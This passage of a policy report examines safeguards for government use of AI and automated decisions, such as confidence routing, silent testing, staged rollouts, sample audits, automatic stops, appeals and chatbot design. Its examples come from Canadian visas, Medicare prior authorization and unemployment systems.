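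Federal officials say that advance approval helps to reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients have called Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot "horrendous" (Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the pilot and says they show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm (Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). These complaints come from the pilot's first months and don't show what share of the denials were wrong or whether AI caused them.

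### Sending doubtful cases to staff

An agency can also let software decide the cases where its confidence is high, even if the decision is a refusal, and send the rest to officials. This works only if the software's confidence is low in the cases it gets wrong.

Suppose software would get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. The agency sends the 200 with the lowest confidence scores to officials, who get 10% of them wrong. The table compares a score that picks out most of the software's mistakes with one that is no better than chance.

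| | Useful score | Useless score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the 800 cases the software decides | 10 | 40 |
| Mistakes in the 200 cases officials decide | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **30** | **60** |

With the useless score, the agency pays for 200 human decisions and ends up with more mistakes than if the software had decided every case. Even the useful score stops helping if officials get 20% of the doubtful cases wrong, which could happen because those cases are probably hard for people too.

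Canada's visa tiers use a form of confidence routing, but only for approvals. According to Meurrens Law, the confidence in each machine-made rule reflects how consistently past applications that fit the rule had the same outcome. The score therefore predicts what an officer would do. If officers have misread a rule for years, software trained on their decisions will repeat the mistake with high confidence. Any software can also assign high confidence to a wrong decision about a worker whose employer reported the wrong wages, because nothing in the file looks unusual.

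An agency can ask a language model how sure it is, but the reply is also generated text and may have little to do with the model's accuracy. The agency could instead run the model several times and send a case to staff if the results differ, though copies of the same model share many errors. Either way, it needs to check the confidence scores against cases with known answers. An accurate score of 99% on 10,000 results means that about 100 are wrong. If experts' checks suggest that 500 are wrong, the agency should stop relying on the score.

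A good confidence threshold can also become outdated. A handbook that Laferrière and McPherson describe prompts IRCC staff to ask, after launch, whether the threshold is still appropriate.

### Running silently, then releasing in stages

An agency can test software before it affects anyone by running it on each new case while officials decide without seeing its result. Only the officials' decision counts. Experts then decide the cases in which the software and the officials disagree, without knowing which result came from the software. They should also check some cases in which the two agree, since both can be wrong. Wisconsin tested its unemployment model in a similar way, but treated the officials' decisions as correct.

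Silent running can expose wrongful grants and wrongful denials before they do any harm. It saves no staff time while it lasts, and finding rare faults may take a while. If a certain mistake doesn't appear in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, the agency can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one case in 1,000. A mistake that affects one case in 10,000 could easily go unnoticed in a sample that size.

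A silent run also can't show how people will react to the system. In Michigan, it could have exposed MiDAS's faulty wage calculation. But the agency wouldn't have sent any questionnaires during the run, so it couldn't have learned how many people would miss one in an online account they no longer used.

In a staged release, the software affects a small group first. IRCC began with online visitor visa applications from China in April 2018, so a fault at that stage could have affected only applicants from one country. It added India that August and extended the system to other countries in January 2022. IRCC chose visitor visas partly because the decisions were fairly simple and the stakes lower than for permanent residence, though Nalbandian points out that the stakes aren't low for someone who wants to see a dying relative.

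A staged rollout makes other people wait longer for any benefits, and the first group bears the risk. An agency also has to learn from each stage before it starts the next. IRCC added India before it had finished assessing the benefits of the Chinese pilot. By December 2022, it had also started extending its spousal tool to other programmes without monitoring whether the tool had shortened waits overall.

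Early results may not apply if the agency changes the process, as Britain's tax authority did when it dropped the payroll check from its child benefit scheme. Canada was more careful about differences between applicants and built separate models for China, India and the rest of the world.

### Checking a sample and stopping automatically

After launch, the agency can have officials re-decide a random sample of the software's cases. IRCC did this in its visa pilot by giving officers, every day, 10% of the applications whose eligibility the model had approved, without telling them it had approved them. According to Nalbandian, the officers agreed with the model 99% of the time up to February 2020.

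For every 1,000 Chinese applications, the check would have required officers to decide about 40 again, which would have taken about four of the 40 hours that the model saved. Because the officers don't know which files the model has approved, they can't defer to it.

The 99% measures how often the officer agreed with the model's approvals, not how often the model was right. In the other 1%, either the model approved someone it shouldn't have or the officer would have refused someone who was eligible, and a third person would have to look at the file to tell which. The check covers only approvals, so it can't detect whether the model is sending too many people from one country to the slower queue. An agency that lets software refuse people should check a sample of refusals as well.

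Checking a sample finds mistakes gradually, whereas an automatic stop suspends the software as soon as its results look abnormal. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions a day and normally refuses 200 people. Chance alone would push refusals above 240 only about once in 1,000 days, so the agency could set the software to stop when refusals pass 240 and stay off until someone has found the cause. IRCC's daily counts of applications in each tier can reveal the same kind of change, but a person has to notice it and act.

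Automatic stops work best against a sudden fault that causes many refusals, such as a botched update. They miss faults that cause the system to refuse the wrong people without changing the total number of refusals, and faults that grow slowly. If a system has been faulty since its first day, the fault will look normal when compared with the system's own past decisions, so the agency should also compare the system's refusals with those of the officials it replaced.

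False alarms also do harm. A recession could change the mix of claims, setting off an alarm that stops the software when the most people need money. If the software reviews existing benefits, the agency can keep paying people while it investigates. New claimants have to wait, unless the agency has kept enough staff to take over or is willing to pay them provisionally.

### Appeals to someone who can reverse the result

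An appeal can correct a wrongful denial if the person who hears it can consider new facts and overturn the result. IRCC promises in its principles that applicants will keep the same routes of appeal when it uses automation, according to *Responsible Use of AI in Immigration Decision-Making* (McEvenue and Mann, 2021). Appeals take less work than reviewing every case because officials look only at disputed ones, but they don't correct errors when the applicant gives up.

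People also need to know what to dispute. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants often can't tell whether automated sorting affected their case. Das and colleagues studied Reddit posts in which applicants tried to work out together why officers had refused them. One traveller had wanted only to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours. He reported having C$1,500 for it, but his refusal letter said his finances were insufficient.

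These posts aren't a representative sample, and only about 5% of those collected came from groups specifically about visitor visas. But officers make all of Canada's visa refusals, so a human decision evidently doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. A letter that stated how much money the traveller needed would have helped him more than knowing whether software had sorted his file.

### Safeguards for chatbots

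Nobody approves a chatbot's answers before people read them, so the safeguards have to be in the conversation. Canada's AI Answers provides links to official pages, which let users catch a wrong answer. This fails if users don't click, or if the link leads to a long page that doesn't mark the relevant sentence.

A chatbot can ask clarifying questions, as GOV.UK Chat now does, to avoid answers that are correct for most people but wrong for the person asking. This takes time, and the answer can still be wrong if the chatbot doesn't ask about a relevant detail. A chatbot can also refuse questions that are outside its scope or that official guidance doesn't answer. This reduces wrong answers but leaves more people without an answer, so the refusal should tell them where to go next.

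Often that will be a member of staff, ideally one who can see the conversation so far. IRCC has a related system that uses AI to sort about 4 million emails a year by what people are asking about, so that staff can deal with them more efficiently. A handover does little good if nobody answers the phone, so an agency that cut its helpline when it launched a chatbot may have removed the chatbot's main safeguard.

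Agencies could also apply the idea behind approval-only automation to chatbots. A chatbot could tell people that they may qualify and should apply, but leave any finding that they are ineligible to an official determination. Some ineligible people would then waste time applying. But a wrong answer would be less likely to stop an eligible person from applying, and anyone the agency refused would have a decision to appeal.

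### When there aren't enough staff

Budget cuts may force agencies to stop reviewing every case, even if they have no better method. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" and said "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

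The department oversees food stamps, but Rojas was talking about IT work and security, not benefit decisions. He said AI agents should have minimal privileges, and should run without a person only if the agency has good risk management and has analysed its networks. He also wanted continuous monitoring, which amounts to a human on the loop. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop because of the threat AI poses to security.

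A staff shortage is a good reason to replace review of every case with something that takes less staff time, but not to drop oversight. Automating only approvals still requires enough officials to decide the harder cases promptly, and sampling requires experts with enough time to check the sampled cases properly.

### Decisions to keep away from AI

Some critics object to starting with the choice of safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits and consider how to introduce it without first deciding whether it is appropriate.

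The case for ruling out some uses is strongest where these safeguards can't work. Sampling and appeals find many mistakes only after the decision, which may be too late for a child the state has taken from their family or a refugee it has deported. None of the safeguards would satisfy people who believe that someone accused of fraud deserves a human judge.

However, irreversible harm is also a reason to care about accuracy, because officials can wrongly deport people too. An agency could bar AI from making such decisions and still test it without acting on its answers, or use it to alert officials to evidence they have missed. A permanent ban is much harder to justify for routine benefit claims, because experts can decide them again and agencies can usually correct errors with back pay.

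### Who answers for the results

Other proposals focus on consequences for the agency. Sill (2026) calls for clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, a commentary for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. These requirements would cover systems that agencies buy as well as those they run themselves, so an agency couldn't escape responsibility by blaming its supplier.

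In Canada's visa pilot, a director general approved the officers' rules and became the official decision-maker for every eligibility approval the system issued. Nobody could examine all those cases, but a senior official can reasonably answer for the rules and for how well staff monitor them. Making one official responsible would matter more for refusals, since people seldom complain about an approval.

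Financial penalties can also make a supplier more careful. In the WISeR pilot, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't penalize wrongful denials that nobody appeals. Medicare could instead base the penalty on a random sample. If experts rechecked 500 of a company's 10,000 denials and found 25 wrong, or 5%, Medicare could withhold payment for 5% of all the denials. That would be an estimated 500 wrongful denials, including those that patients never appealed.

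An agency that faces penalties only for AI's mistakes has a reason to give decisions back to officials, even if officials make more mistakes. To avoid this, a legislature could have independent experts recheck a sample of all the agency's decisions, and hold the agency to the same error rate whether officials or AI made them.
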